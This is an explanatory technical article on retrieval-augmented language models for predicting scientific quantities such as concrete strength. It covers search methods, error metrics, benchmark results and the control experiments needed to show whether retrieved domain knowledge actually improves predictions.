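# Retrieved domain knowledge in language-model predictions for science and engineering: accuracy gains and unverified claims

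## Prediction from domain variables and the role of retrieval

Much of the practical work in science and engineering consists of estimating an unmeasured quantity from measured ones. A chemist may want to predict the toxicity of a new molecule, or an engineer the strength of a concrete mix before it is made. The inputs and outputs of these predictions are domain variables, which are measurable quantities with a meaning in their field. Statistical models have made such predictions from tables of past cases for decades. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, now make them too, often with a searchable knowledge base of documents, database records or past measurements.

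### Predicting the strength of a concrete mix

Concrete is a mixture of cement, water, sand and gravel, sometimes with additives, that hardens over days and weeks. Laboratories measure its compressive strength by crushing a sample and recording the pressure at which it fails, in megapascals (MPa). The UCI Machine Learning Repository's public dataset *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007) contains 1,030 such tests with eight inputs: the amounts of seven ingredients and the age of the concrete. According to RDocumentation, a site for software manuals, the rows come from 17 experimental sources.

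The task is to predict the strength of a concrete mix from variables such as cement content, water content and age. In SCI2S's *Concrete dataset*, a copy of the table hosted at the University of Granada, cement ranges from 102 to 540 kilograms per cubic metre, water from about 122 to 247, and age from 1 to 365 days. For example, a model might be given a new mix with 350 kilograms of cement and 175 of water per cubic metre and asked to predict its strength at 28 days.

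The conventional method is gradient-boosted trees, best known through the programs XGBoost and CatBoost. A decision tree splits the past mixes by yes-or-no questions (is the age under 7 days? is there more than 300 kilograms of cement?) until each group is small, then predicts a new mix's strength as roughly the average of the group it falls into. Because one tree is crude, boosting fits another tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of its correction, and repeats this hundreds of times.

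TabPFN is a neural network for tables that the company Prior Labs pretrains only on synthetic data. For a new task, it takes the past mixes and the new mix as input together and returns a forecast in one pass, with no further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that models of this type outperform boosted trees on the standard benchmarks for small and medium tables.

A language model gets the same rows as text. The new mix becomes a line such as "cement 350 kg/m³, water 175 kg/m³, age 28 days, compressive strength", and the model continues with a number. The prompt can also include in-context examples, which are rows with their measured strengths filled in. These may be picked at random, fixed in advance, or retrieved because they resemble the new mix. They affect the answer only through the prompt and do not change the model's weights.

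Unlike the other two models, the language model can use the column headings. The boosted trees and the basic version of TabPFN make exactly the same forecast if cement, water and age are renamed A, B and C. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about concrete, and the word "water" next to a number can help it use some of that knowledge.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Pretrained knowledge has gaps and goes out of date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy, and it has three steps.

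1. Search: the system turns the question, or the data row, into a query and ranks the passages in the knowledge base by how well they match it.
2. Insert: it copies the best few passages into the prompt.
3. Answer: the language model writes its reply from the question and the passages together.

For the concrete mix, the search might return a textbook paragraph on water content or a few rows of laboratory records for similar recipes. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly divides the method into retrieval, knowledge integration and generation.

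The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and stored each one as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its content. A second network turned the question into a vector of the same kind, and the search returned the passages whose vectors gave the largest product with it. The text generator was BART, a model with 400 million parameters, small by present standards. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

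p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the top-ranked passages z. Each passage "votes" for the answers that it makes likely, and its vote counts for more the better it matches the question. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together. Most later systems skip that step and paste the passages into the prompt of a finished model. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry*, for instance, put the five best documents ahead of each question.

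Retrieval should lead models to invent fewer facts because people can read, correct and replace the passages in a knowledge base. Knowledge learned in training is spread over a model's weights, where people cannot easily inspect or correct it, and the model may fill a gap with a fluent falsehood, called a hallucination. Lewis and colleagues tested the idea on quiz clues in the style of the television show Jeopardy. Human judges compared 452 pairs of clues, one from BART alone and one from BART with retrieval, and found the version with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART alone more factual in 7.1%.

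That is a large difference, but the task suits the method, because facts about novelists are written down and a good search finds them. The strength of a mix that nobody has cast is not recorded anywhere. Retrieval can supply a general rule about water or the results for similar mixes, but the model still has to get from there to a number. The model also still uses its memory when it has retrieved passages. On one set of factual questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Memory can also supply wrong answers, and the reader of a RAG answer cannot tell from the text alone which parts came from the passages.

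### Routes by which domain knowledge reaches a prediction

Retrieving text is one of five common ways to bring a field's knowledge into a forecast, and people combine them.

- Retrieved text. The prompt contains passages about the subject, such as the textbook paragraph on water.
- Retrieved measured cases. The prompt contains past mixes with known strengths, chosen for their likeness to the new one. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a hackathon for materials science and chemistry, includes a system of this type for peptides, short protein chains that assemble into fibres or spheres. It searches 989 past experiments and proposes laboratory conditions. In 69% of 198 test cases it got at least four of the five conditions right, though the team gave no figure for the same model without the search.
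- The model's own memory. Nobody retrieves anything, and the variable names alone bring out pretrained knowledge.
- Priors and penalties in a statistical model. A prior states what the modeller assumes about a quantity before using the data, for example that the effect of water on strength is probably negative. A penalty makes the fitting procedure pay for forecasts that break a rule, such as strength rising when only the water increases.
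- New input features. The engineer, or a language model, computes an extra column from the existing ones. For concrete the obvious candidate is the ratio of water to cement, 0.5 in the example mix.

When domain knowledge enters as a prior, a penalty or a new feature, a statistical model computes the forecast, and a language model at most suggests one of these. This makes mistakes easier to trace, because the suggestion is a formula or a number that anyone can inspect. It is much harder to trace how a passage in a prompt affects the forecast.

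### Measuring the error

If a model predicts strengths of 32, 39 and 44 MPa for three mixes whose actual strengths are 30, 40 and 50 MPa, its absolute errors are 2, 1 and 6 MPa. The mean absolute error (MAE) is their average, 3 MPa. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, here √(41/3), or about 3.7 MPa. Squaring gives larger errors more weight, so an RMSE far above the MAE is a sign of a few bad predictions among many good ones.

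R squared (R²) compares the model's squared misses with those of a forecaster who always predicts the average measured strength. That forecaster would predict 40 each time, and its squared misses would be 100, 0 and 100, for a total of 200. The model's squared misses total 41, so R² is 1 − 41/200, or about 0.80. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does only as well as the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

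*Explainable Machine Learning Analysis of Temperature Effects on Mechanical Strength* (2026) reports all three measures for fibre-reinforced concrete. On mixes held back for testing, XGBoost's predictions were off by 3.97 MPa on average (MAE). Its RMSE was 6.68 MPa, which points to some much larger misses. Its R² was 0.90, meaning that its squared error was a tenth of that of the constant guess. The same model's RMSE was only 3.22 MPa on the mixes used for training, which is why accuracy should be judged on cases the model has not been fitted to.

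Some tasks require predicting a class instead of a number, such as whether a concrete mix will reach 40 MPa. The usual measure for these tasks is ROC-AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly picked positive case higher than a randomly picked negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, fitted an ordinary logistic regression to heart patients' records and got 0.81. The model therefore gave the higher risk to the person with coronary artery disease in about 81 of 100 pairs of one person with the disease and one without.

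For the UCI concrete table itself, *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models of tabular data, has the following errors.

| Model | RMSE in MPa, default settings | RMSE in MPa, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 9.56 | 8.54 |
| Linear model | 8.23 | 8.16 |
| XGBoost | 4.76 | 4.24 |
| TabPFNv2 | 4.26 | 4.17 |
| CatBoost | 4.21 | 4.23 |

The measured strengths range from 2.3 to 82.6 MPa, according to the documentation of Yellowbrick, a charting library, so an error of a little over 4 MPa is good. The linear model's error is about twice as large because strength does not vary linearly with the inputs, especially age. Nearest neighbours, which averages the most similar past mixes, performs worst. A retrieval system that found similar mixes and did little further analysis would work in much the same way. The results vary by about 0.4 MPa from one split of the data to another, so the small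 gaps among the three best models mean little.

Error figures from different studies are hard to compare. Riegler and colleagues fitted a plain linear regression to the same table and got an RMSE of 10.49 MPa, more than 2 MPa above that of TabArena's linear model. A claim that added knowledge "reduced the error to 8" therefore can't be evaluated unless the error of the same set-up without that knowledge is also reported.

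Language models can predict about as well as conventional models when given examples. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models rows from 20 scientific datasets and compared their predictions with those of TabPFN, tuned XGBoost and a tuned random forest (an average of many decision trees). With no examples, the language models' median R² was −0.335, worse than guessing the average. With five examples, it was 0.346, against −0.081 for the conventional models. With 100 examples, the two groups were about equal, at 0.865 and 0.846. The language models' advantage therefore appears when data are scarce, and Ma and colleagues trace most of it to the variable names.

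One hackathon team in *From Knowledge to Action* tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on two other collections of concrete mixes. Without examples, its RMSE was 12.7 MPa for blended cements and 23.7 MPa for alkali-activated concrete, a less common type made without ordinary cement as the main binder. With examples, it came close to tree-based models trained on similar amounts of data.

### Domain claims

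A language model usually gives reasons along with its predicted number unless asked for the number alone. Those reasons contain domain claims, which are statements about how the variables in a field behave. For the example mix, these claims could take four forms.

- Direction: more water makes the concrete weaker.
- Size: an extra 10 kilograms of water per cubic metre costs 2 MPa.
- Mechanism: strength rises quickly at first and then more slowly because the reaction of cement with water, called hydration, slows down.
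- Source: Yeh's 1998 paper in *Cement and Concrete Research* reports the effect of water.

Claims about direction, size, mechanism and source need different evidence. A table of test results can show the direction of an effect and, with more care, its size, but not its mechanism. The strength model in *BOxCrete* (2026) reproduces the fast gain between days 1 and 5 and the slow rise from day 14 to day 28, which agrees with the account of hydration, but a model can fit that curve without containing any chemistry. To check a claim about a source, somebody has to open the paper. Until somebody makes one of these checks, the statement is an unverified domain claim, however sensible it sounds.

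A single answer can also be right in one of these forms and wrong in another. Riegler and colleagues asked three language models to propose priors for the concrete table and for the heart data. Every model got the direction of every effect right, including the negative effect of water. The sizes were often wrong, and in many cases the models stated them with too much confidence. The prompt told the models to simulate consulting the literature, and for the heart data they cited well-known projects such as the Framingham Heart Study to support their numbers. These studies exist, but their names alone don't show whether they support those particular numbers.

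Correct claims did not improve the forecasts either. The RMSE on concrete was 10.492 MPa without the suggested priors and between 10.474 and 10.596 MPa with them, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The table's roughly one thousand tests already showed the effect of water. The hackathon team also saw no apparent improvement when it added expert knowledge about concrete to GPT-4.1's prompt, though it ran the model only once per setting. Zhong and colleagues, however, found that retrieval raised scores on chemistry questions by a relative 17.4% on average, although one of their eight models got worse. Most of those questions have an answer in words or a molecular formula, so they are more like the Jeopardy clues than the crushing test.

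Any such system should be tested for whether the added knowledge lowers the prediction error or only changes the wording. A forecast of 38 MPa looks better founded when it comes with a paragraph on hydration and a citation, but it is no closer to the measured strength. The test needs a control, in the simplest case the same model and prompt without the added knowledge, and a set of concrete mixes whose strengths the model could not have learned. The second requirement is hard to meet with the UCI table, which has been on the public web since 2007.

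## Building and searching the knowledge base

Retrieval can improve a forecast only if the knowledge base contains the relevant knowledge and the search finds it. Engineers building such a system choose the sources, cut them into passages, index the passages and decide how to turn a new case into a search. A mistake at any of these steps is hard to spot later, because the language model's answer is as fluent from poor passages as from good ones.

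### Choosing the sources

For the concrete mix, the knowledge base could draw on textbooks, research papers, design codes (the official rules for building structures), curated databases and a laboratory's own test records. A textbook gives general rules, a paper usually covers a few mixes under particular conditions, and a database holds many measurements with little explanation.

Engineers can also use a language model to build a database from published papers. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) describes one for concrete tests, which covers the mix, the properties of the cement and its substitutes, the curing conditions and the specimen size. The team then trained conventional models on the database to predict compressive strength.

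The best source depends on the task. Zhong and colleagues compared six sources for chemistry using GPT-3.5-turbo. On tasks such as designing molecules and predicting reactions, 143,000 passages from patents raised the score from 29.0 to as much as 56.7, while textbooks left it at about 30 or below. On college exam questions, textbooks raised the score from 49.2% to as much as 52.5%, and patents made almost no difference. A far larger collection, 32.7 million passages from scientific papers, helped little on either kind of task. Searching all six sources together gave the best exam score (53.5%) but did worse than patents alone on molecules and reactions.

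### Splitting the documents into passages

A paper covers too many subjects for one search score to describe it, so engineers split it into passages. Passages that are too short lose their context. For example, "strength fell by 12 MPa" is useless when the mix is named in the previous passage. If the passages are too long, the one useful sentence is surrounded by many irrelevant ones.

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a typical way to build and search a knowledge base. Its knowledge base holds two Chinese design codes, one for concrete structures and one for steel. The system splits them at their headings, then splits any piece longer than 400 characters at line breaks, with 50 characters of overlap between neighbours. It also tags each piece with the types of structure it applies to, so that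 a search can skip irrelevant pieces. If no pieces match the filter, the system searches the whole knowledge base.

Amiri and Bocklitz (2025), in *Chunk Twice, Embed Once*, tested ways of splitting papers into passages, using 952 questions about 151 chemistry papers. Passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) did worst, and longer ones did better until the gains levelled off. Low overlap between passages was generally best. Splitting at a fixed length did about as well as splitting by section.

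### Searching by shared words and by embeddings

BM25, the standard method for searching by shared words, gives each passage a score for each word of the query and adds them up:

score = sum over query words of rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × L)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. The length correction L equals 1 − b + b × (passage length / average length), so long passages don't score higher just because they contain more words. The constants k and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. The rarity of a word that occurs in n of N passages is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

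Suppose a knowledge base has 10,000 passages, of which 5,000 contain "water" and 100 contain "superplasticizer", an additive that makes concrete flow more easily. The rarity is 0.69 for "water" and 4.60 for "superplasticizer", so the additive counts for almost seven times as much. Each further occurrence of a word in a passage adds less to its score. In a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity by 1, two by about 1.4 and ten by about 2.0, and the multiplier always stays below 2.2.

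BM25 cannot match "w/c ratio" with "proportion of water to cement", because the wording differs. Embeddings can. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, as in the system of Lewis and colleagues, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine similarity of the query vector q and the passage vector r:

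similarity = (q · r) / (|q| × |r|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For q = (3, 4) and r = (4, 3) the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

In Amiri and Bocklitz's tests, the choice of embedding model mattered more than the method of splitting the text. Models trained specifically for search did better than models trained on scientific or chemical text but not for search. *ChEmbed* (2025) combined the two kinds of training by tuning a general search model, nomic-embed-text-v1, on chemistry, which raised its mean reciprocal rank from 0.781 to 0.882 on a test with chemistry papers. Mean reciprocal rank is the average over all questions of a score that is 1 when the right passage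 comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third, and so on.

Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a passage 1 / (60 + rank) points for each list it appears in. A passage that ranks first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, roughly twice the score of a passage that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other.

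The system may then rerank the best 10 to 30 passages with a slower model that reads the query and each passage together, which would take far too long for millions of passages. Finally, it puts the best few, often three to five, into the prompt. In the chemistry system from *MolE-RAG* (Chan, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), the prompt starts with the instruction, followed by five passages, a description of the molecule, five similar molecules with known outcomes, and the molecule to predict.

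### Turning a case into a query

A question such as "How does water affect the strength of concrete?" contains the words that a search needs, but a prediction task starts from a row of numbers such as "350, 175, 28". BM25 will match "350" with a passage about a 350-millimetre beam. Embeddings handle numbers badly too. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions like "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The right answer scored higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result for four-digit numbers was exactly 50%. The sentences were about finance, but *NumColBERT* (2026) describes the same weakness in embedding search generally. A search for mixes with a water-to-cement ratio below 0.5 may therefore rank a passage about 0.7 as highly as one about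 0.4.

Molecules pose a similar problem. Chemistry software often writes a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of letters and symbols that encodes its atoms and bonds; for aspirin it is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. Few articles about aspirin contain this string, so a BM25 search for it finds little. Embeddings also work better with names. Across 5,000 pairs of molecules, *ChemPile* (2025) found that embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.722 with chemical similarity for systematic names and 0.521 for SMILES strings. In *MolEmb* (2026), a general embedding model picked the right description for a molecule out of 2,970 about 3% of the time. After training on matched pairs of molecules and descriptions, several models passed 73%.

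The language model cannot be relied on to name a molecule from its SMILES string. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) tested the chemistry model ChemDFM on 896 approved drugs, and it wrote the correct name from the SMILES string for only 62 of them. It could say what the drug treats in 38.8% of cases when given the name, but in only 2.1% when given the string.

Chan and colleagues therefore build the query from three parts: a description of the task, keywords that a language model generates once per task, and the molecule's name, which they look up in the public database PubChem. They remove catalogue numbers from the names and use the SMILES string only when no name is available. The table shows the same method applied to the concrete mix.

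| Part of the query | Molecule | Concrete mix |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | whether the molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier | compressive strength of concrete at 28 days |
| Generated keywords | names of laboratory tests, biological pathways, synonyms | hydration, curing, water-to-cement ratio |
| Name of the case | common name of the drug | ordinary concrete without additives |

The last row shows a difference between the two tasks. Each drug has its own name, so each query retrieves different passages. Concrete mixes have no names, and the column headings are the same in every row. Unless the query describes the mix in words ("high water content", "with fly ash"), every mix retrieves the same passages, and the search supplies only a general rule that an engineer could type into the prompt once. In *14 Examples of How LLMs Can Transform Materials Science and Chemistry* (2023),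 a report on an early hackathon, the Text2Concrete team wrote "high water/cement ratio reduces strength" into the prompt without searching for passages.

A language model can also write the whole query. In *Retrieval-Augmented Feature Generation for Domain-Specific Classification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prediction goal, the column labels and a description of the data. The model wrote a query, a Google search returned three Wikipedia articles, and the model picked the most useful one. The query depends on which factors the model already treats as important. If it leaves out curing temperature, for example, the search may miss passages about it.

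### Turning measurements into sentences and records

Test results usually sit in spreadsheets, which text search handles poorly. *Materials Dual-Source Knowledge Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Local Large Language Models in Photocatalysts* (2025) describes a system for metal sulphides that use light to produce hydrogen. The system searches the team's experimental results and published papers separately. A fixed template turns each row of experimental results into a sentence. For concrete, such a sentence might be "A mix with 340 kg of cement and 180 kg of water per cubic metre reached 38 MPa after 28 days." Before answering, the language model summarises what both searches return under five headings, including composition, synthesis method and hydrogen production.

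On 12 questions from experts, the system's answers improved in factual correctness and reasoning, but that is too few questions to show how large the gain is. The template also doesn't solve the problem with numbers. Every mix produces nearly the same sentence with different figures, and embeddings are bad at telling those sentences apart. Comparing the numbers directly is a safer way to find the most similar mixes.

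A structured knowledge base goes further by giving each fact a labelled field. Lee, Choi and colleagues built one for catalysts that help split water into hydrogen and oxygen (*Structured domain knowledge enables trustworthy materials science question-answering with large language models*, 2026). They narrowed 11,027 papers to 2,343. Their software sorted the paragraphs by subject and synthesis method, and extracted the target material and the precursors, solvents, additives and substrates used to make it.

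The system then had to answer 202 questions, each by naming the only paper that matched the detail described. The plain search used embeddings alone. The improved search cut the question down to its technical terms, split it into parts if the first attempt failed, and combined embeddings with BM25.

| Knowledge base | Plain search | Improved search |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text of the papers | 21.3% | 47.0% |
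| Structured records | 71.3% | 85.6% |

These figures are for GPT-4o. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, scored lower in every cell, but the set-ups ranked in the same order. The structured records alone gave a larger gain than the improved search alone. They also made the system cheaper because the passages were shorter. The best set-up cost $17.80 to run and the worst $29.20.

The test suits the method, because the team wrote each question around a distinctive detail and revised it until only one paper fitted. Accuracy also falls as the knowledge base grows. With Llama 3.3, it was 92.1% when the base held only the 123 papers that answered the questions, and 75.7% with all 2,343. Adding 5,000 papers about batteries made little difference (75.2%), probably because they are easy to tell from papers about catalysts. The system does not convert units, so a search for a value in one unit can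 miss comparable results in another. A database about concrete that mixes megapascals with pounds per square inch would have the same problem.

### Nearest, relevant and useful passages

"Good retrieval" can mean that the index returns the passages nearest to the query, that those passages are relevant, or that they make the prediction more accurate. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

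Large indexes often use approximate search, which saves time by skipping most of the comparisons but can miss some of the vectors closest to the query. Amiri and Bocklitz avoided this by computing every similarity exactly, so when their search missed the evidence for an answer, the cause was the embeddings or the way the text was split.

Measuring relevance requires deciding which passages count as right. Rathi, Chawla and Andreopoulos (2026), in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality*, had a language model write 19,484 questions from the abstracts of 9,742 scientific papers, half about the paper's problem and half about its method. They searched the titles and abstracts of 463,971 papers for each question and counted how often the source paper was among the top three results.

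| Search strategy | Questions about the problem | Questions about the method |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per paper | 46.3% | 46.8% |
| Same, with a rewritten question | 39.7% | 45.9% |
| Rewritten question, then reranking | 47.5% | 52.8% |
| Three rewritten questions, lists fused | 38.6% | 44.2% |
| Language model decides whether to search | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| ColBERT | 92.8% | 94.8% |

ColBERT stores a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. It matches each token of the question with the most similar token in the paper and adds up the similarities, so a single technical term can decide the result. Rewriting the question did not help on its own, and it made the results worse on questions about the problem, perhaps because the new wording was less like the paper's. Once the right paper had been found, the answers were about equally good for every search strategy, and another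 language model rated them 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

Rathi and colleagues point out that ColBERT's lead may be partly due to its different embedding model. One small model both wrote and answered the questions, and only the source paper counted as correct, although other papers may also answer the question. Still, with one vector per paper, the source was missing from the three nearest papers more than half the time.

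A passage can also resemble a question in wording without answering it. For a question about how water affects the compressive strength of ordinary concrete, a passage on how water affects its flow, or on the strength of concrete without cement, uses almost the same words. *DeepEra* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write such decoys and added them to the passages for scientific questions. Embedding models often failed to tell them from the genuine ones. The paper's own reranker first identifies the question's subject and the kind of answer it needs, then scores each passage against these from 0 to 1 and discards those below 0.8.

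On the harder set of questions, it ranked the right passage first 66.6% of the time, against 59.4% for BGE, a widely used reranker. But BGE had the right passage in its top three more often (82.6% against 76.4%), which matters when the prompt has room for several passages. A strict filter may be throwing out some of the right ones.

The studies of catalysts, search strategies and decoys all measure question answering, not prediction. When the task is to name a paper, finding it nearly completes the task. For a new concrete mix, a search can return only relevant passages and still leave the forecast unchanged. In Chan and colleagues' tests on molecules, for example, the better query improved predictions only slightly over no retrieval. A relevance test would also count a record of a similar mix as a miss, because it does not answer the question about the new one, yet that record may reduce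 the error more than any textbook paragraph.

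## Control experiments for testing whether domain knowledge helps

Comparing a retrieval system's prediction error with and without retrieval shows whether the new prompt helped, but not which part of it did. Retrieval also changes the prompt in ways that could reduce error without a search. Adding five passages to the prompt for a concrete mix makes it longer, usually adds an instruction such as "use the documents below", and brings in many words about concrete. One passage may mention that ordinary concrete reaches 20 to 40 MPa, which would improve the model's guess for every mix, whatever its water content. If the system also adds past mixes with known strengths, they show the model the format of the answer and the usual range.

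A control experiment changes one part of the prompt or the method and keeps the rest the same. The table uses the earlier example mix (cement 350, water 175, age 28).

| Control | What changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No-retrieval baseline | Same model and prompt, nothing retrieved | The model would have done as well alone |
| Random passages | Unrelated passages of the same number and length | Any extra text would have helped as much |
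| Random measured cases | Past mixes picked at random instead of similar ones | Any solved examples would have helped as much |
| Anonymised names | "350, 175, 28" without headings | The numbers alone explain the accuracy |
| Shuffled names | "water 350, age 175, cement 28" | Words from the right field are enough |
| Names from another field | "pulse 350, weight 175, dose 28" | Any meaningful words are enough |
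| Deliberately wrong knowledge | A passage stating that more water makes concrete stronger | The model ignores what the text says |
| Strong model without language | TabPFN or boosted trees on the same rows | A conventional model would have done as well |

### Random passages

The random-passage control splits the gain from retrieval into two parts. The improvement from no passages to random passages is the effect of adding any text, and the further improvement from random to retrieved passages is the effect of relevance. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) calls these effects priming and targeting. In its experiment, models detected which of 19 human values, such as tradition or security, a political sentence expresses. The knowledge base held 58 passages about those values, and the control replaced the two retrieved passages with two random ones.

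The models were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false labels. Google's Gemma 3, with the full document in its prompt, scored 0.181 without passages. Random passages added 0.001, and retrieved ones added a further 0.020. DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the team trained on the task, gained 0.027 from random passages and 0.003 more from retrieved ones. A test with and without retrieval would have shown a gain of 0.02 to 0.03 for both models, but not that random passages accounted for most of DeBERTa's gain and almost none of Gemma's.

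A random-passage control works only if its passages match the retrieved ones in length. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a test on Bangladeshi law, the first set of irrelevant passages was about a quarter as long as the retrieved text. The team rebuilt the set to a median of 2,000 characters, against 2,002 for the retrieved text. For 11 of the 398 questions, a supposedly irrelevant passage still overlapped with the retrieved ones.

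The prompt's instructions can also distort the control. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. With irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it got 83.7% right with no passages and a different instruction. The control therefore measured the effect of the instruction as well as the value of relevant text. For predictions about concrete, the prompt should ask for a prediction in every condition and allow the model to use its own knowledge.

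Experimenters also choose where the random passages come from. A random page of a concrete handbook still contains domain knowledge, so comparing retrieved pages with random ones measures how much the search helps. To measure how much the handbook itself helps, experimenters need to compare its pages with text of equal length on another subject.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) showed that the choice of passages affects accuracy even when context length does not change. Two small models were given 20 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. When the other 19 closely matched the question, Phi-2 answered 24.5% of questions exactly right. Replacing 15 of them with less related passages raised this to 30.5%. The other model also gave more exact answers after the replacement, but this gain disappeared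 with longer passages.

### Can random passages improve answers?

Random passages make a poor control if they improve the answers. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues reported gains of up to about 35% from unrelated documents. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *The Powerless Noise* with about 2,900 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained up to 18 random Wikipedia passages, followed by a passage with the answer next to the question.

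They reproduced the gain with the original settings and then changed them one at a time. The original prompt limited answers to five tokens, and the software cut off every answer after 15 tokens. The table shows how often Meta's Llama 3 answered correctly.

| Settings | No random passages | 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| With the chat format the model was trained on | 67.5% | 35.2% |
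| Also with a limit of 100 tokens | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Also without the five-token demand | 87.0% | 85.1% |

Adding random passages seemed to raise scores by 53 points under the original settings and lower them by 32 under the next. Neither figure is strong evidence about the effect of random text, because 73.6% of Llama 3's answers to the original prompt contained placeholder text such as a row of underscores, and many answers in the chat format were cut off before giving the actual answer. After the last change to the settings, all five models did slightly worse with 14 random passages, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a softer instruction, Qwen2.5 was the one exception, gaining 2.2 points.

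These results aren't evidence against the random-passage control, but they show that the no-retrieval baseline must work properly first. If a model often gives an unreadable answer to a short prompt, almost any added text may look like useful knowledge. Researchers should read a sample of the raw answers from every condition and report how many they could not parse.

### A worked example with invented figures

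Suppose a team tests a retrieval system on 200 concrete mixes. The mean absolute error is 8.0 MPa without retrieval, 7.5 MPa with random passages and 7.4 MPa with retrieved ones. Retrieval lowers the error by 0.6 MPa, but random passages alone lower it by 0.5 MPa. Relevance accounts for the remaining 0.1 MPa, a sixth of the gain.

These averages come from a limited sample, so the team also needs to know how uncertain they are. For each mix, it subtracts the absolute error with retrieval from the absolute error without it. The 200 paired differences have an average of 0.6. Pairing helps because some mixes are hard to predict under any condition, and subtraction removes much of that variation. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 6 MPa, which means that retrieval improves some forecasts a lot and worsens others almost as much. The standard error of the average is then

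6 / √200 ≈ 0.42 MPa.

The 95% confidence interval, about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, runs from −0.2 to 1.4 MPa. It includes zero, so the team can't yet conclude that retrieval helped. If the differences between retrieved and random passages vary as much, the interval for the effect of relevance runs from about −0.7 to 0.9 MPa.

The number of mixes needed to detect a gain is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gain)².

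Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. Detecting a gain of 0.6 MPa requires about 780 mixes. Detecting a gain of 0.1 MPa requires about 28,000, far more than the UCI concrete table holds.

A smaller standard deviation greatly reduces the number of mixes needed. At 3 MPa instead of 6, about 200 mixes would be enough to detect a gain of 0.6 MPa. Averaging several answers to the same prompt may reduce the standard deviation if much of the variation comes from the model's randomness. The formula assumes that the mixes are independent, so if the 200 mixes come from only ten laboratories, the results are less certain than the formula implies.

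### Controls for examples, names and knowledge

A system that retrieves similar past mixes needs a control that uses the same number of randomly chosen mixes in the same format. Chan and colleagues ran the equivalent control with five molecules from the training set, and using similar molecules worked much better than using random ones. They did not run a control with random passages for retrieved text, so it is unclear how much of the slight gain from their better query came from the relevance of the passages.

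Ma and colleagues used control prompts to test whether variable names help. Anonymised prompts left out the input names and gave the output a generic label. Shuffled prompts moved every input name to a different column but kept the correct output name. Other prompts replaced all the names with those of an unrelated dataset from another field. Correct names helped most, shuffled names helped little, and names from another field did not help.

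They also tested whether the model uses its knowledge of typical values, such as a mix containing hundreds of kilograms of cement. They kept the names but multiplied or divided each column by its own undisclosed factor, between 5 and about 32. The matching anonymised prompts used the same factors, so any difference between the named and anonymised prompts still came from the names.

Removing the names may not hide the subject. An unnamed column with the values 3, 7, 28 and 90 suggests the age of concrete, because concrete is usually tested on those days. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) hid information in several steps. They removed the name of the property, reversed and rescaled its values, and finally replaced the characters in the SMILES strings with others. They checked the method on 45 boiling points from Wikipedia, many of which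 the models had memorised. Stronger models could still recover the values when the team hid only the name or only transformed the values. Recall fell to chance only after the team also disguised the molecules.

Giving the model deliberately wrong knowledge tests whether it uses the retrieved text. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) replaces key names in passages with others of the same type, so the text stays fluent and on topic. If a passage with the false statement that water strengthens concrete makes the predictions worse, the model is using the passage. This does not prove that a correct passage helps, because the model may already know the correct rule. If neither passage changes the predictions, the model is probably ignoring both.

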